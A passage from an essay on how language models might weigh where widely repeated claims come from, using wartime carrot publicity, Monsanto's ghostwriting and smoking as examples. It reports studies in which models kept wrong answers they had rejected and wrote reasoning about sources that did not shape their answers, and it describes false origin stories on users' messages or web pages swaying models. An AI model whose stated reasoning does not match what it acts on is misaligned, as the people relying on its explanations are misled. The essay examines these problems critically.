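A model can discount a claim's popularity without knowing the claim's history, though. As the earlier calculations showed, even an unconfirmed suspicion of a campaign removes most of the value of counting pages. The model can treat the origin as unknown and look for better evidence. This answers the objection for the model's own reasoning, but if the model also tells the user where a claim came from, it should be able to point to a source that the user can open.

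Another worry is that a model would mainly scrutinize sources that its training text already portrays as disreputable. It might check an oil company's report for a hidden motive but not a charity's. Schuster and colleagues found a preference for official sources, so government campaigns might get the least scrutiny.

A model could ask why a claim is common no matter who makes it, and ask the same about denials of the claim. Goldman notes that whole research fields may exaggerate their findings to attract funding. A developer could also test for uneven treatment by giving a model the same claim and evidence, changing only the sponsor's name, and comparing its confidence. People would still have to decide whether any difference was justified, because a fair model shouldn't always treat sponsors alike. For example, a health ministry in a country that jails its critics deserves less trust on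 some subjects than one in a country with a free press.

Stories about hidden sponsors are also common in propaganda, and the Fort Detrick story is one of them. Anyone who believed it could dismiss the evidence for an African origin of HIV as an attempt to shift the blame, and a model that had learned to distrust common claims might do the same.

A model can guard against this by treating a story about a claim's origin as a claim that also needs evidence. A telegram documents the KGB's campaign and internal emails document Monsanto's ghostwriting, while the Fort Detrick story began with an anonymous letter. Checking for documents would lead to the right answer in all three cases, but the model would have to distinguish a document from a confident assertion, which models don't do reliably.

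Users can also supply false histories of a claim. Someone might tell a model that the makers of nicotine gum invented the link between smoking and lung cancer, and then ask whether smoking is safe. In principle this should do little harm, because even a model that accepted the story should discount only the pages that repeat the link, and the medical studies would remain as evidence.

In practice, models may not be so careful. A false note about shared sources made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject many reports that it had otherwise accepted. Kawada and Kellis gave nine models suggested answers to arithmetic problems and measured how much weight the models still gave to their prior beliefs. Bayes' rule would keep that weight at 1, but it fell to between 0.20 and 0.65. It fell further when the suggestion came from a software tool than from a user. If false histories work the same way, one on a retrieved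 web page could do more damage than one that a user types in. The model should check a history from either source before relying on it.

### Reasoning, training and telling the user

A developer could have a model reason about a claim's origin while it answers, train it on examples of such reasoning, or have it tell users about the origin when that matters. These proposals carry different risks, and a developer could adopt any one without the others.

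Some evidence suggests that reasoning while answering would help. Reasoning models did best in the tests by Ahdritz and Kleiman, where even the small reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4o, which is probably much larger. Bigger models within a family did not clearly beat smaller ones. Writing out a judgement of each source apparently helped the models act on that judgement. But they sometimes copied a false statement from their reasoning into the answer, even though the same reasoning had warned against it.

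The gap between judging and acting that Kawada and Kellis found on logic problems also appeared on some scientific problems. On these, models adopted up to 99.4% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected in a separate check. Longer reasoning reduced this in one model. When the researchers changed a model's answer by altering its internal activity, its stated verdict could change to match. A model could therefore write a sensible paragraph about a sponsor's motives that had no effect on its answer.

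These experiments supplied source labels or suggested answers, but none asked a model to work out why a claim was common. A direct test could use widely repeated claims, some true and some false, with and without known campaigns behind them. Researchers would ask a model about each claim with and without an instruction to consider its origin. The instruction would be useful only if it made the model more doubtful about the false claims but not the true ones.

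Training a model on such reasoning could lead it to reason this way without being asked. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give less weight to repeated text, but not to explain the repetition. If most worked examples about origins ended by exposing a secret sponsor, the model might learn that promoted claims are false, or start finding sponsors where there are none. The examples should therefore include promoted claims that are true, common claims that nobody promoted, and cases where the right conclusion is that nobody knows.

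Training has another drawback, which follows from Wright's argument about varied criticism. People who look into a claim's origin separately will make different mistakes and can correct one another. If millions of them ask the same model, they will all get its mistakes.

The most modest proposal is for a model to tell users where a claim came from only when the origin matters, and this is probably the best place to start. A user who wants a recipe for carrot soup doesn't need to hear about Lord Woolton's wartime promotion of carrots. But if a user cites the 2000 glyphosate review as the verdict of three independent scientists, the model should mention that Monsanto employees apparently helped to write it, because that affects how much weight the review deserves as evidence. The user can check this in the retraction notice.

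### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers publish rules that bear on these choices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In announcing an earlier version, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda" and linked this to a section called "Seek the truth together". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists other headings from an earlier version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie".

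These principles allow a model to ask where a claim came from, and a ban on promoting an agenda is a good reason to ask about every side's sponsors or none. But "objective" can mean two things when a campaign has shaped the text on a subject. A model could neutrally describe what most sources say, and so pass on a government's version of events. Or it could judge how well the evidence supports that version, which might look like taking sides. The second reading fits better with seeking the truth, although it is harder for a model to follow.

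### The carrot claim, step by step

A model can separate the claim from the campaign that promoted it, look for evidence that doesn't depend on that campaign, and then state the claim as strongly as that evidence allows.

The carrot claim combines the claim that carrots help people who are short of vitamin A to see in the dark with the claim that extra carrots help everyone do so. Wartime publicity blurred the two, and it explains why some pages still do. The model needs no more of the history than that at this stage, and it would lose little if it had never learned about the campaign.

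Two independent pieces of evidence support the claim for people who lack vitamin A. Holm's experiment with rats dates from 1925, long before the blackout, so wartime publicity can't have influenced it. The 2005 trial tested women who already had night blindness, and it could have found no benefit. For people who eat well, the evidence is against the claim, since a body with enough vitamin A often stops making more of it from carrots. A hundred lifestyle pages repeating the claim without citing research would not change this.

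The model can then answer that carrots can improve night vision in people who lack vitamin A, but that eating more of them does little or nothing for people who already get enough. It doesn't need to mention the war unless the user asks where the belief came from. In that case, it can say that British wartime publicity spread the belief, and that it is unproven whether this was part of a plan to deceive the Germans.

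### The same steps for smoking

Governments and health charities have spent decades warning people that smoking causes lung cancer. Many pages say so because of these campaigns, and a model should not count each of those pages as separate evidence. But if the model only discounted the pages and did nothing else, a well-established fact would look doubtful.

The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer doesn't depend on the campaigns against smoking. Studies had linked heavy smoking to the disease by 1950, before governments began their large campaigns. Later studies followed smokers and non-smokers for years and found the same link. The tobacco industry had the money and the motive to refute these findings, and it failed. By Wright's standard this is a strong consensus, because it survived criticism from people who wanted it to be wrong.

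The industry's pamphlets expose a weakness in the procedure. They often cited independent research, so a model that searched only for independent studies could have accepted them as good evidence. The model also has to check how the studies were chosen and look for any that were left out. A review that sets its inclusion criteria in advance is much more reliable than a list from anyone defending a product.

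After these steps, the model should say plainly that smoking causes lung cancer. It shouldn't weaken this to "health authorities say", or volunteer that governments have promoted the claim, since a reader could easily take either as a sign of doubt. If a user asks why the claim is so common, the model should mention the campaigns along with the research that led to them.
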